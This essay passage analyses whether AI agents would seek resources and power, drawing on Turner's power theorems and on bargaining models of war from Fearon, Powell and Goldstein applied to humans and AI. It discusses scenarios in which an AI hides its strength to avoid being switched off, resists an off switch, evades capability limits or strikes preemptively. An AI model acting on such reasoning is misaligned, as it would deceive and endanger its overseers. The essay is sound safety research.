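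They admit that their theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The model also makes expansion easy. Extra resources never do any harm, and the agent can act in every region at once, so work on the meadow never distracts it from the factory. The agent always finds the best plan, which no real system can do. Other agents enter the model only as part of how a region behaves, and the agent can predict that behaviour. If the meadow had an owner likely to sabotage the panels, the agent might gain nothing overall by building them.

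The philosopher Christian Tarsney makes a more general objection in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range of goals and situations, so a proof that assumes one kind of environment can give it only limited support.

### Keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) made fewer assumptions about what the agent wants. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, written partly in response to sceptics such as Pinker, LeCun and Zador, they asked how agents would behave if they had no instincts and did whatever best served their goals.

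The agent moves through a *Markov decision process*, which resembles a board game for one player. The board has a finite number of squares, or *states*. Each move leads to another square, sometimes by chance, and a *reward function* R assigns points to every square. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later points count. If γ is close to 0, the player cares almost only about the next square, and if it is close to 1, the player is very patient. An *optimal policy* is a rule for moving that earns the most discounted points.

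Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In symbols, the power that a player has in state s is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most points the player could collect from s onwards, and E averages this over many possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the player is already in s and can no longer affect those points. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as the player becomes more patient.

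Suppose each square's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A player that can never leave its square has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. If the player can choose between two squares and stay on the better one, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With nine squares to choose from, its power would be 9/10. Each extra square increases the player's power, but by less than the one before.

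The researchers also wanted to know which moves are optimal for most goals. They shuffled a reward function's rewards among the squares in every possible way and counted how often each move was best. For example, suppose a robot can either shut down or stay on and then settle permanently in room A or room B. The three outcomes are worth 3, 1 and 0 points in some order, so there are six possible arrangements. Shutting down is best in the two where it is worth 3 points, and staying on is best in the other four. If there were 99 rooms, staying on would be best in 99% of arrangements.

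Turner and colleagues proved general versions of this result for environments in which the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one. They also applied it to the video game Pac-Man. A patient player should avoid the ghosts under most scoring systems, few of which resemble the real one, because a player can do far more in the game alive than dead.

These proofs are about shutdown and options, but a claim about possessions needs a result about resources. Turner and colleagues offered only a conjecture about resources, that optimal policies for very patient agents tend to accumulate them at the expense of other agents. They wrote that they did not yet understand formally when seeking power would disempower others. The proofs also concern optimal policies, while Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to policies that systems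 learn in practice.

### Sheep, robbery and the trouble with counting

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to predicting what agents will do by counting their options. He imagines replacing the robot's off switch with Dreamland, a huge network of states that the robot can never leave, where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. Dreamland offers more options than the rooms, so by the same reasoning most agents should go there. If they would, there is an easy way to make AI safe. If they wouldn't, because one way of counting sheep is much like another, then the number of options is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

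The second answer is surely right. A machine that wants paper clips gives no value to any sheep-counting state. But then we are predicting its behaviour from what it wants, and it needs wire to make paper clips. Thorstad's objection undermines the inference from counting states, but not the simpler point that making things takes materials.

He also doubts that we can learn anything about real goals from shuffled ones. Someone who helps an old lady across the road could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead, and most ways of shuffling that person's values would favour one of the crimes. That doesn't mean the person nearly became a criminal, because values come from upbringing or training, and the number of possible crimes doesn't make any of them more likely. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They noted that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but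 thought it might still be hard to avoid rewards that encourage harmful power-seeking.

Thorstad's central distinction is between what would help an agent and what the agent will do. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. Wanting some power also doesn't imply wanting all of it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which may seek power without destroying every competitor because they may also care somewhat about the welfare of people elsewhere.

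As evidence that AI can have such scruples, Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise a bad plan when somebody describes it, but it is weaker evidence of how an agent would behave hours into a hard task, when the harmful step is less obvious and nobody has asked about it.

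Thorstad argues against the very strong claim that many AI agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He accepts that most people sometimes pursue money, and says he hopes his employer will keep paying him every month. But wanting to be paid is a material motive, and the argument for peaceful AI requires machines to have none. That argument would fail even if every machine had only ordinary wants like this one and pursued them scrupulously.

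### If the goals were random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what we could predict about a rational agent whose desires were chosen at random. Suppose it must decide, once, whether to seize a mine or leave it alone. The agent is as likely to prefer the world in which nobody touches the mine as the world in which it seizes the mine, even though a mine is useful. Gallow proves that, under his assumptions, random desires are equally likely to favour either of any two acts.

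Gallow finds that random desires make an agent more likely to leave less to chance, to preserve its own desires and to choose acts that give it more choices later, but he finds no general bias towards acquiring resources. One critic objected that resources are useful for what an agent can do with them afterwards, so most agents would acquire them early and spend them later. Gallow replied that this depends on how the agent handles a series of decisions, such as whether it sticks to a complete plan made at the start or decides afresh at each step. He was not at all confident about what randomly chosen desires would lead to in the critic's case.

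Tarsney thinks that the claim about power contains some truth but may not predict much. His agents maximise expected utility, which means they choose the option with the highest average score, weighted by probability. He shows that we often cannot say which option gives an agent more power without knowing its final goals. For example, a farm lets its owner produce bread or beer, and a boatyard lets its owner produce ferries or trawlers. Neither gives access to everything the other does, so an agent that seeks power in general has no reason to prefer one. A third option that offered both businesses and everything else in the county would clearly give more power than either. This helps to explain his conclusion that the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

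Studying random goals helps show what follows from rationality alone, which seems to be not very much. But nobody chooses an AI's goals at random. People build AI to write software, discover drugs and run warehouses, and all of these tasks require computing time, money or materials. The work people give artificial agents is therefore the best evidence that these agents will have material motives, and the theorems add little to it.

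### How much computing power is enough?

How much of a resource an agent wants depends on the price as well as the goal. Suppose an agent with R units of computing power completes its task with probability

1 − e^(−R)

where e is about 2.718. One unit gives it a 63% chance of success, two units give it 86% and three give it 95%, so each unit helps less than the last. Success is worth 1 to the agent and each unit costs c. It therefore wants the R that makes the following as large as possible:

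1 − e^(−R) − cR

A little more computing power is worth buying as long as it adds more to the chance of success than it costs. The gain per unit is e^(−R), so the agent stops when e^(−R) = c, which gives

R = ln(1/c)

At a price of 0.05, the agent wants ln(20), or about 3.0 units. At 0.001, it wants ln(1000), or about 6.9. If two such agents share a supply of ten units, they want 6.0 in total at the first price and leave 4.0 unused. At the second price they want 13.8, so at least one has to go short, even though their goals haven't changed.

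The shortage in this example would hardly be worth a fight. If the agents split the ten units equally, each has a 99.3% chance of success instead of 99.9%. Because each also spends less, its net loss is about 0.4% of the value of success. If the price rose to about 0.0067, each agent would want exactly five units and the shortage would disappear.

On other tasks, each agent might need eight units and be able to do nothing with fewer. Only one agent could then succeed, and an equal split would waste all ten units. The number of agents matters too. At the earlier, higher requirement, ten units are enough for three agents but not for four. Software is easy to copy, so a fourth agent could be added with little effort.

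Efficiency can reduce the pressure. According to *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a text on Omohundro's website, autonomous systems would want to use the resources they have more efficiently, as well as acquire more. If a better algorithm doubled the work each unit of computing power could do, the agent would want about 1.8 units instead of 3.0 at a price of 0.05, and ten units would be enough for five agents.

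### Copies with one goal and copies with two

Scarcity does not make agents rivals if they all want the same thing to happen. Suppose two copies of a model are searching for a cure for one disease, and each wants only that somebody finds it. If they have R₁ and R₂ units of computing power and their attempts are independent, the probability that both fail is

e^(−R₁) × e^(−R₂) = e^(−(R₁ + R₂))

Only the total matters, so neither copy gains by taking units from the other. If a unit must be worth at least 0.001 for them to use it, they want 6.9 units in total, and ten are enough. If each copy cared only about curing a different disease, they would want 13.8 units in total. Ten would then be too few, and each unit one copy took would be a loss to the other.

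Real copies would probably make some of the same mistakes, which would make a second attempt less useful but would not give the copies a reason to compete. They might still disagree about which line of research was more promising if they had seen different evidence. They could settle that by sharing what they know, since neither cares who gets the credit.

Bostrom thinks advanced software agents might not much value the survival of any particular copy. They could duplicate themselves, move between machines or swap memories, so for some purposes their final goals might identify them better than their bodies or personalities. A copy that wanted only the cure could hand over its chips and shut down as soon as another copy could make better use of them, a sacrifice few people would make for a colleague.

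But copies often work for different people, and then being identical will not prevent them from competing. Imagine two patients who need an operation, each with an assistant that runs on the same model. Both assistants try to book the surgeon's only free hour on Friday, and only one can succeed. They are identical apart from their instructions, which are to get the hour for their own patient. Neither is seeking anything for itself. They are pursuing a rivalry that already existed between the patients.

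A group whose members cooperate can still fight outsiders, as ant colonies do. A thousand copies of an AI with one shared goal might never quarrel, yet they could compete with a nearby town for electricity.

### Modest goals, short jobs and rules

An agent whose goal is easy to satisfy should need few resources. If it is content with a 95% chance of success, it wants about three units of computing power, however cheap a fourth is. The economist Herbert Simon called this *satisficing*. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an agent that could even have the goal of using as few resources as possible.

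Bostrom showed that a modest goal has to be specified carefully to limit an agent's use of resources. Suppose an agent wants exactly 32 paper clips and tries to maximise the probability that it has made them. After making the last one, it can count them again, then build a better instrument and check each one against the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if using resources has no downside and the agent has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop. The formula for computing power gives a similar result, since ln(1/c) grows without limit as c approaches zero. Even a small penalty for using resources would eventually stop the checking, as would a goal of being 95% sure.

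Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention a different problem with satisficing. An agent that accepts any plan above a certain standard will accept a modest plan, but nothing in its goal rules out one that takes far more resources than it needs, such as building a second, more powerful agent to do the job.

Short tasks limit an agent's demand for resources more reliably. Solar panels that take three years to repay their cost are of no use to an agent whose task ends today. Similarly, in Turner and colleagues' model, if a player cares only about the next square and rewards are random, it is no more likely to enter a room with many exits than a room with few. This fits Drexler's picture of short-lived, specialised models. But such models may still use a lot of resources during a task. An agent with an hour to test a new drug design might reasonably try to use every idle processor in the building.

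Impatience limits an agent's expansion less reliably than a deadline does. An agent that gives less weight to events the further off they are may still keep expanding, because, as Bostrom pointed out, it discounts the resources it will use in the future as well as the benefits. From today's point of view, a spacecraft launched in a hundred million years brings in almost nothing, but the resources needed to launch it also count for almost nothing, so the agent may still plan the launch.

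Rules can also limit demand. A firm might tell an agent to stay within a budget or to use only the computers on a list. How well this works depends on whether the agent values keeping the rule or only treats it as an obstacle. Omohundro expected capable systems to treat barriers to self-improvement as problems to solve. He thought even an aversion to changing its own code might not stop a system, because it could build another agent to run the changed code instead. Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank is more reliable, since he cares about what the rule protects and would not hire someone else to do the robbery. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's terms, he has a large d, which only an enormous gain would outweigh.

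### Buying and taking

An agent that wants something doesn't have to take it by force. *Rational agents have universal drives* lists the ways of getting resources that others hold as "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". Trade often has the fewest drawbacks, since seizure is risky, can damage the goods and leaves the agent without a willing supplier next year. According to Thorstad, Gallow adds that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to deal with.

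Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss two writers who went further. Mark Waser argued that intelligent systems must become ethical because cooperation and trade are useful for almost any goal. J. Storrs Hall appealed to *comparative advantage*, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. For example, a lawyer who types faster than any secretary still benefits from hiring one, because she can't spend the hours she types on legal work.

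Comparative advantage shows that trading with a weaker partner beats having no dealings with them, but not that it beats taking what they own. Suppose an AI needs water from a town's reservoir and could buy it for 10. Seizing it would cost 4 in damage and risk, plus 9 in lost future trade, so buying is cheaper. If the AI became so much stronger that damage and risk cost only 0.5, the total would fall to 9.5 and seizing the water would be cheaper. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reach the same conclusion in their model, where agents trade only as long as trade brings them more than force would. They think Waser's argument is reasonable while machines are not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

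Trade therefore depends on a rough balance of strength, on something that deters seizure, or on agents that care about the people they deal with. Trade also doesn't remove the desire for resources, since an agent that buys water wants it just as much as one that steals it.

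## How a dispute over resources turns into war

If seizing a town's reservoir would cost an AI less than buying the water, the two sides would not necessarily fight. The town could lower its price until the AI would do better to buy the water than to attack and damage the pumps, and the town would also be better off than if it were attacked. Rivalry over the water therefore does not explain why the two sides would destroy part of what they both want.

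In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon described the central puzzle about war. Both sides lose something by fighting, even the winner, so both would have been better off agreeing to the final outcome at the start. He thought that many familiar explanations don't solve this puzzle. They don't explain why the two sides failed to find a settlement that both preferred to war, even if it is true that no world government stops countries from fighting, or that each side expected to gain more than it lost.

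### The bargaining range

Suppose that A and B dispute a prize worth 1, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A an amount a and costs B an amount b. On average, war is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. A therefore prefers any share above p − a to fighting, and B prefers peace as long as A's share stays below p + b. Both sides prefer a settlement that gives A a share x if

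p − a < x < p + b

This set of divisions is the *bargaining range*. For example, if the prize is worth 100, A has a 60% chance of winning and war costs each side 10, A can expect 50 from fighting and B 30. Both do better from any division that gives A between 50 and 70 than from fighting. The range is 20 wide, which is the total cost of the war.

This range exists even when both sides are greedy. A and B may each want all 100, but each can still see that 60 without a war is better than an average of 50 with one. The range depends on what each side could get by force and has little to do with fairness. If A were nearly certain to win, B could keep only a small share of the prize, and this would still be a successful settlement in the model.

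Fearon's result rests on three assumptions. A must have some true probability of winning, whether or not anyone knows it. Neither side can be so fond of gambling that it prefers an even chance of everything to a certain half. The sides must also be able to divide the prize, or make up the difference with money or concessions on something else. He thought these conditions usually held between countries. If they do, a war between rational opponents needs a further cause, and he argued that there are essentially two.

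### Secrets and bluffing

One cause is *private information*, meaning what one side knows about its own strength or resolve that the other does not. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 80%, while B puts A's chance at 50%. With the same prize and costs, A expects 70 from fighting and won't accept less. B expects 40, so it will let A have at most 60. No division satisfies both, even though war would leave them with less to share.

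In Fearon's model, two fully rational agents with the same evidence should agree on who would probably win a war, so if they disagree, at least one knows something the other doesn't. They could settle the disagreement by sharing what they know. But each also wants a good deal, so it has a reason to exaggerate its strength, or to hide it if an opponent could use the information to prepare.

Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders believed they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much their own army had improved. If they had announced this, the Russians would have had no reason to believe them, and explaining how they planned to win would have made winning harder.

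War can also start when both sides agree about their relative strength. Suppose A and B are disputing a resource worth 100, and everyone knows that A has a 60% chance of winning a war. Fighting would do damage worth 10 to A and either 10 or 35 to B, and A thinks B's two figures are equally likely. If A demands 70, B accepts in either case. If A demands 95, B accepts only if its damage would be 35, and otherwise fights, which leaves A with an average of 50. The higher demand is worth 72.5 to A on average, so a rational A makes it and accepts an even chance of war.

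A would learn little by asking B how much a war would hurt it, because B would always claim that it would hardly mind. In July 1914, Russian officials warned Germany that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings had little effect. A government can make its threats more believable by doing something a bluffer would be unwilling to do, such as mobilising an army. But the measures that best prove its resolve may also make war more likely.

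Private information explains long wars less convincingly. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell notes that after a few years of fighting, both sides in a civil war usually understand each other's strength and resolve quite well. Yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. He also points out that Britain went to war in 1939 because it had become increasingly confident that it was unwilling to give Hitler what he wanted, not because it was unsure what would satisfy him.

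### Promises about next year

Fearon's other cause is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them cannot be trusted to keep it. This can happen even if neither side has secrets.

Suppose that A and B have a prize of 100 to divide this year and another 100 next year. A war this year would settle both divisions and cost each side 10. A now has only a 10% chance of winning, but by next year it will have an 80% chance. If B fights immediately, it can expect

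0.9 × 200 − 10 = 170

If B waits, it can get at most 100 this year. Next year, A could expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 from a war, so A will accept no less than 70, and B can keep at most 30. Waiting is therefore worth at most 130 to B, which is less than B expects from attacking now, so B attacks.

A can expect only 10 from the attack, and the two sides together lose 20, so both would prefer a deal that gave B 175 over the two years and A the other 25. But A would then have to accept 25 or less next year, when it could get 70 by force. Even if A sincerely promises to do so, B has no reason to rely on the promise.

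If A's chance of winning will rise only to 30%, it can expect 20 from a war next year. B could then keep up to 80 next year, so peace would be worth up to 180 to B, compared with 170 from fighting. Peace is possible but not certain, because B needs at least 70 next year to make waiting worthwhile, and a tough negotiator on A's side might limit B to 60.

Powell derived a general rule for such cases. In this example, where next year's prize counts as much as this year's, bargaining fails if the amount A can secure by force grows by more than the two sides together save by staying at peace, which is 20. If A's chance of winning rises to 80%, the amount it can secure rises from 10 to 70, an increase of 60, so bargaining fails. If its chance rises to 30%, the increase is 10, which is too small to make bargaining fail. The break-even point is a 40% chance next year.

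Fearon stressed that B attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept once A was stronger, not because it expects A to invade later. B understands A's motives perfectly, and neither wants a war.

A similar problem arises if the disputed object is itself a source of strength. In 1939, the Soviet Union demanded that Finland give up some small islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they feared he would use the islands to press for more. Conceding them would have kept the peace if the two sides' strength had been fixed, but it was dangerous because it would have made the next demand harder to resist.

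A first-strike advantage can also make promises unreliable. Suppose that A would win 75% of the time if it struck first but only 45% of the time if B did, and that they are fighting over a prize worth 100, with war costing each side 10. A can expect 65 from striking first, so it needs at least that much to keep the peace. B can expect 45 from striking first, so it will leave A no more than 55, and no division satisfies both. Fearon doubted that this situation often causes wars on its own, since the countries that fought in 1914 had previously lived at peace with the same weapons. He thought it more likely that a first-strike advantage narrows the bargaining range and makes other problems harder to solve.

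### A prize that nobody can divide

Some prizes seem to rule out compromise. Two agents that each need eight units of computing power gain nothing by splitting ten. Fearon accepted that an indivisible prize could in principle make war rational, but he thought such prizes were rare because the sides can usually take turns, draw lots or pay each other. He notes that Mafia bosses apparently avoided wars by allocating construction contracts by lottery.

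Powell went further and argued that indivisibility is not a separate cause of war. War over an indivisible prize is a kind of lottery in which both sides suffer losses from fighting. They could avoid those losses by holding a peaceful lottery with the same odds. Suppose the prize is worth 100, A has a 60% chance of winning, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The peaceful lottery is then worth 60 to A and 40 to B, while war is worth 50 and 30. Even agents that love gambling should prefer the peaceful lottery, because it offers the same gamble without the losses.

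The difficulty is that the loser of the draw may still have an army, and its chances in a war are no worse than before. Powell compares the problem to a contract dispute in which both companies would rather use an arbitrator than go to court. Arbitration saves them money only if the loser can't ignore the decision and sue anyway. An indivisible prize therefore creates a commitment problem, and agents that could make binding promises would not need to fight over it.

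He adds that the cost of staying armed can also lead to war. Suppose a town pays 5 a year to guard its reservoir, and could permanently remove the threat by fighting a war that costs 40. If it expects to need the guards for more than eight years, the war is cheaper. Simple bargaining models usually leave out what weapons and guards cost in peacetime.

### Could people and machines strike a deal?

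In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model to a possible conflict between people and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could substitute for human labour across much of the economy. He accepts that most conflicts do not end in war, but argues that the usual obstacles to a settlement would be especially large in this case.

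He begins with the difficulty of estimating who would win. Developers measure AI with tests, but nobody knows how to convert a multiple-choice exam score into a chance of victory. Training can produce strategies that designers did not foresee, and the systems may behave differently outside test conditions. Some weapons that kill humans, such as nerve gas, would not harm a computer. People have also never fought an AGI, so they lack the evidence that countries have from past wars with each other about how another would go.

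A bargaining range can remain even when both sides are uncertain who would win. If both gave the machines a 50% chance, with a wide margin of error, they could still agree on a division. Goldstein therefore needs reasons to expect the two sides to disagree about the odds, and he gives three. AI systems and humans might draw different conclusions from the same data. Many people might assume that machines will always be docile, and so put the human chance of victory at 100%. Both sides would also have reasons to bluff.

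The suggestion that two sides might draw different conclusions from the same evidence doesn't fit Fearon's strict model, which assumes fully rational agents, but that may be a weakness of the model. His theory implies that leaders should become less confident of winning a war when an opponent refuses to back down, yet he knew of no clear case in which leaders had drawn that conclusion. He suggested that ordinary errors in dealing with a complicated world might explain more disagreements about military strength than secrets do. If so, Goldstein is right to worry about two kinds of mind that make different errors.

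An AI would probably gain more by hiding its strength than by exaggerating it. A country may win concessions by displaying a new missile, but an AI that showed it could break into power stations would likely be switched off if people were still able to do so. Its position would be closer to Japan's in 1904, when Japan had an advantage it could not reveal without losing it.

### A rival that is getting stronger

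Goldstein's second concern is that AI could gain power quickly. He gives three reasons: more data and computing power tend to produce better systems, some abilities appear suddenly as systems grow, and AI may increasingly help to improve AI. He worries most about sudden jumps, and cites later work by Fearon arguing that rational opponents may be able to keep bargaining through a gradual change.

In the two-year example, people are B and the machines are A. People have a reason to attack first, while they still can, and the machines would prefer them to wait. This gives some support to Clarke's guess that people would start any such war, but the reason doesn't depend on inherited aggression, since a calm government might reach the same decision by calculation. Goldstein adds that the machines could foresee such an attack and strike before it came.

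An early attack might not be a war, because if one company runs the system in a few buildings, people could end the dispute by cutting the power. The argument about preventive war applies to a later stage, when the machines are strong enough to inflict serious losses on an attacker but expect to become much stronger.

Some bargains would themselves change the balance of power, as the Finnish islands might have done. Goldstein gives the example of a dispute over whether an AI may improve itself. Allowing a little self-improvement would make the AI a little stronger in the next round of bargaining, while accepting an off switch would weaken it in every later dispute. He thinks compromise on such matters would be especially difficult.

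He proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow. In the two-year example, a limit that kept the machines' chance of winning below 40% would make peace possible, and the machines would have a reason to accept it. Without the limit, B attacks and A can expect only 10, but if A's chance rises to just 30%, a settlement could give it at least 20 next year. Fearon likewise noted that a rising country can benefit from giving up some of its new strength if this prevents an attack. The limit would have to be hard to evade, because the machines would gain by breaking it once the danger of an early attack had passed.

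### Stopping places

Goldstein's third concern is how far a war would go once it began. Even enemies usually prefer some limits, such as sparing hospitals, as long as both respect them. He models this as a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. Each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both choose limited war and 0.1 if both choose total war. If only one side respects the limits, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3.

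Let q be the probability that the opponent will respect the limits. Respecting them is worth 0.4q on average, while total war is worth 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q), or 0.1 + 0.2q. Respecting the limits is worth more if q is above one half, so each side will hold back if it thinks its opponent will probably do the same. Two sides that would both prefer a limited war can still end up in a total one if each expects the other to break the limits.

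The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people solve such problems with *focal points*, options that stand out so clearly that each side expects the other to choose them. If players win a prize for choosing the same positive number without talking, they tend to pick 1. In war, a coastline, a national border or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons can be a focal point. If an army stops at the coast, its enemy can easily tell that it has stopped and can see at once if it sets sail, whereas the middle of a plain offers no obvious place to stop.

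Schelling thought that a limit on war works better if both sides have something similar to lose. A government may spare enemy cities so that the enemy has a reason to spare its cities in return. Goldstein fears that people could not offer AI an equivalent bargain, because AI might have no cities or territory, and no clear distinction between soldiers and civilians. Its data centres might also be in human cities, where people could hardly attack them without endangering the people nearby.

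Fearon and Powell both doubted that coordination failure explains war. Fearon thought it far-fetched that two governments whose only problem was coordination would fail to reach an outcome they both wanted, since they could talk to each other. This objection is weaker against Goldstein's argument, because that argument is mostly about limits within a war, when each side has good reason to distrust what the other says. But people and machines could still discuss limits in advance, so they would not have to rely on a natural boundary such as a coastline.

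Goldstein may also underestimate how much machines would have to lose. The data centres they run in are as easy to locate as cities. He adapts a proposal from the physicist Leo Szilard to publish a list that pairs each human city with a computing cluster that people would destroy if the machines destroyed that city. Such a list would make sense only if the machines valued the clusters. Elsewhere, Goldstein suggests that AI may not care much about physical resources or territory, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier argument that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to want resources.

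Goldstein also suggests giving AI its own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, and giving AI systems physical or partly biological bodies. If a poison could harm both humans and AI systems, both would have a reason to ban it. He thinks a mind without a body could be harder to make peace with, because the two sides would share no bodily weakness that they could agree not to attack. Zador and LeCun made the more usual argument for peaceful machines, in which they expected a mind without an animal's survival instinct to be less dangerous.

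### Conflicting goals and roughly equal power

Goldstein limits his argument to AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can reason strategically, and are about as powerful as humanity. The argument does not cover futures where even one of these conditions is not met.

A dispute over resources requires more than different goals. A machine that wants to prove theorems and a family that wants to grow apples may never meet, or they may trade. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues with examples from nature that powerful agents with different goals overwhelmingly settle into mutual benefit, avoidance or indifference, and that there is no reason to expect otherwise of people and AGI.

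The first part of this argument fits the bargaining model, in which peace is also the normal result. But Goldstein has given specific reasons to expect a difference, above all the speed at which one side could gain power, and examples from nature can't refute them if no animal has ever changed that fast. War can also become likely over time even if most disputes end peacefully. If the chance of war were only 1% a year, and each year were independent, the chance of at least one war in a century would be about 63%.

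The condition of roughly equal power matters even more. Goldstein says that much weaker systems would pose little risk, and that the model doesn't apply to dramatically stronger ones, just as it doesn't apply to people who step on anthills. Strictly, the formula still works for stronger systems. If A has a 99% chance of winning a prize of 100 and would lose 1 by fighting, it will demand at least 98. B can have peace only by giving up nearly everything. People facing an AI that strong might avoid war but would still lose most of what they wanted to protect.

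Goldstein's conditions are also somewhat in tension. Faster growth in AI's power gives people more reason to start a preventive war, but it shortens the period in which the two sides are evenly matched. His argument applies best when that growth is fast enough to frighten people but slow enough to leave them several years to act.

It is also unclear who would be on each side. Goldstein describes how AI systems might come to act together, first through strikes and shared funds and later through something like a government. He adds that they could fight without one, as rebels within existing countries. But AI systems that work for different people inherit those people's rivalries, as the two assistants booking the same surgeon did. A company's agents might have more reason to side with the company against its competitors than with other machines against humanity.

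### Machines against machines

The bargaining model applies just as well when both sides are machines. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022), Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni ask why intelligent, rational agents would act in a way that leaves all of them worse off than they could have been, which is the question Fearon asked about countries. According to the introduction to the same series, Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, they list two causes besides private information and commitment problems, namely miscoordination and preferences that make agents prone to conflict.

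The first two problems could become less serious if machines could prove what they knew and bind themselves to their promises, but such machines could still miscoordinate. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 units, and each irrevocably commits to taking 70 in the hope that the other will give way. Both commitments are credible, but neither agent can now back down to avoid a fight. Agents that were still free to compromise might have settled on 50 each.

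Preferences can also prevent a settlement, because some agents may not find conflict costly. The clearest case is spite. Suppose each side in the original example values its own share but subtracts k times the other side's share. If k is one half, the bargaining range shrinks from 50–70 to about 57–63. If k is 1, so that each side values a loss to its opponent as much as an equal gain to itself, the range disappears. If k is above 1, each side would still accept a division that favoured it enough, but no division would satisfy both.

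Spite rules out a deal only if both sides are spiteful. If only A is spiteful, the deal is harsher, but some settlement is always available, however large k becomes, because B will still give up as much as 70 to avoid the cost of fighting.

An artificial agent could behave this way without an animal's resentments. Clifton and his co-authors recommend training environments that don't select for spite, which implies that other environments might. A contest that rewards a system only for finishing ahead of an opponent is an obvious candidate. Lowering the opponent's score by a point is then worth as much as gaining one, which is the same as setting k to 1. This preference is harmless in chess but would do harm if the system brought it to a negotiation over electricity.

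Even without spite, machines might go to war more readily because war would harm them less. An agent that keeps backups and doesn't mind which copy survives loses little when somebody destroys one. If the damage from war in the original example fell from 10 to 1 on each side, the bargaining range would shrink to between 59 and 61. War would then do each side less harm, but a disagreement of more than two percentage points about the chance of winning would be enough to eliminate the range.

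Conflicts that do little harm to AGIs may still be ruinous for bystanders. A series from the Center on Long-Term Risk distinguishes conflict that is harmful by the AGIs' standards from conflict that is harmful by ours. Two systems could fight over a power grid and lose only replaceable hardware, while the hospitals on the grid lost their electricity. The series also concludes that even AGIs trying to do what their overseers want could end up in conflicts that none of the overseers would endorse on reflection, for example because somebody had locked in a poor way of bargaining.

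### Causes without a body

The bargaining model includes a prize, each side's estimate of who would win, what each would lose by fighting, and what each can credibly promise. None of these depends on hunger, offspring or testosterone, so A and B could be two empires, two supermarkets or two programs, and B would still attack in the two-year example. Fearon wrote about countries, which are not organisms either. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, uses the same two causes to argue that countries might fight over who develops superintelligence first.

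So an AI with no evolved desire to dominate anyone could still have a reason to go to war. But the model leaves out much of what people mean when they blame war on human nature. Fearon deliberately set aside irrational leaders, and leaders who benefit from a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, though he thought both were important in practice.

Leaders' private interests can shrink or eliminate the bargaining range. If neither side's leader personally suffers any of the war's damage, the range in the original example shrinks from 50–70 to the single point 60. If one leader would also gain 5 from the war, perhaps by winning an election, no settlement is better than war for both leaders. An AI that negotiates for someone else could have a similar conflict of interest if its training rewarded it for something other than its client's welfare.

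Anger and honour are harder to represent as a loss. Powell mentions research by the political scientist Ron Hassner on sacred places, which people often regard as impossible to divide. Two religions could in theory avoid a war over a shrine by drawing lots for it, but many believers would find the lottery more offensive than the war. A machine that valued the shrine only as a building would have no such objection. The defenders of peaceful AI have a good case here, because some human wars probably do depend on feelings that a machine could lack.

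The model also can't predict which disputes will end in war. Most countries have secrets and most are gaining or losing strength, yet they are usually at peace. In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), the political scientist Erik Gartzke argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Similarly, in forecasts about AI, Goldstein can use the model to identify conditions that would make a war more likely, but not to calculate its probability.

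Machines could not prevent a human attack just by staying calm, because people would still have all the motives that the model omits. Goldstein suggests that political leaders might blame AI for unemployment and attack it to distract from their own troubles, as some historians think Argentina's rulers did when they invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982. He also expects many people to see machines as outsiders, and fear of a group that is gaining power has often preceded ethnic violence.

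## Whether machines could settle disputes that people cannot

People fight partly because they cannot prove what they know or bind themselves to keep their promises. Advanced AIs might be able to do both, which is the best case for peace among them, even if they have goals of their own. One AI could read another's program and run a copy of it to see what it does, which nobody can do with a human leader.

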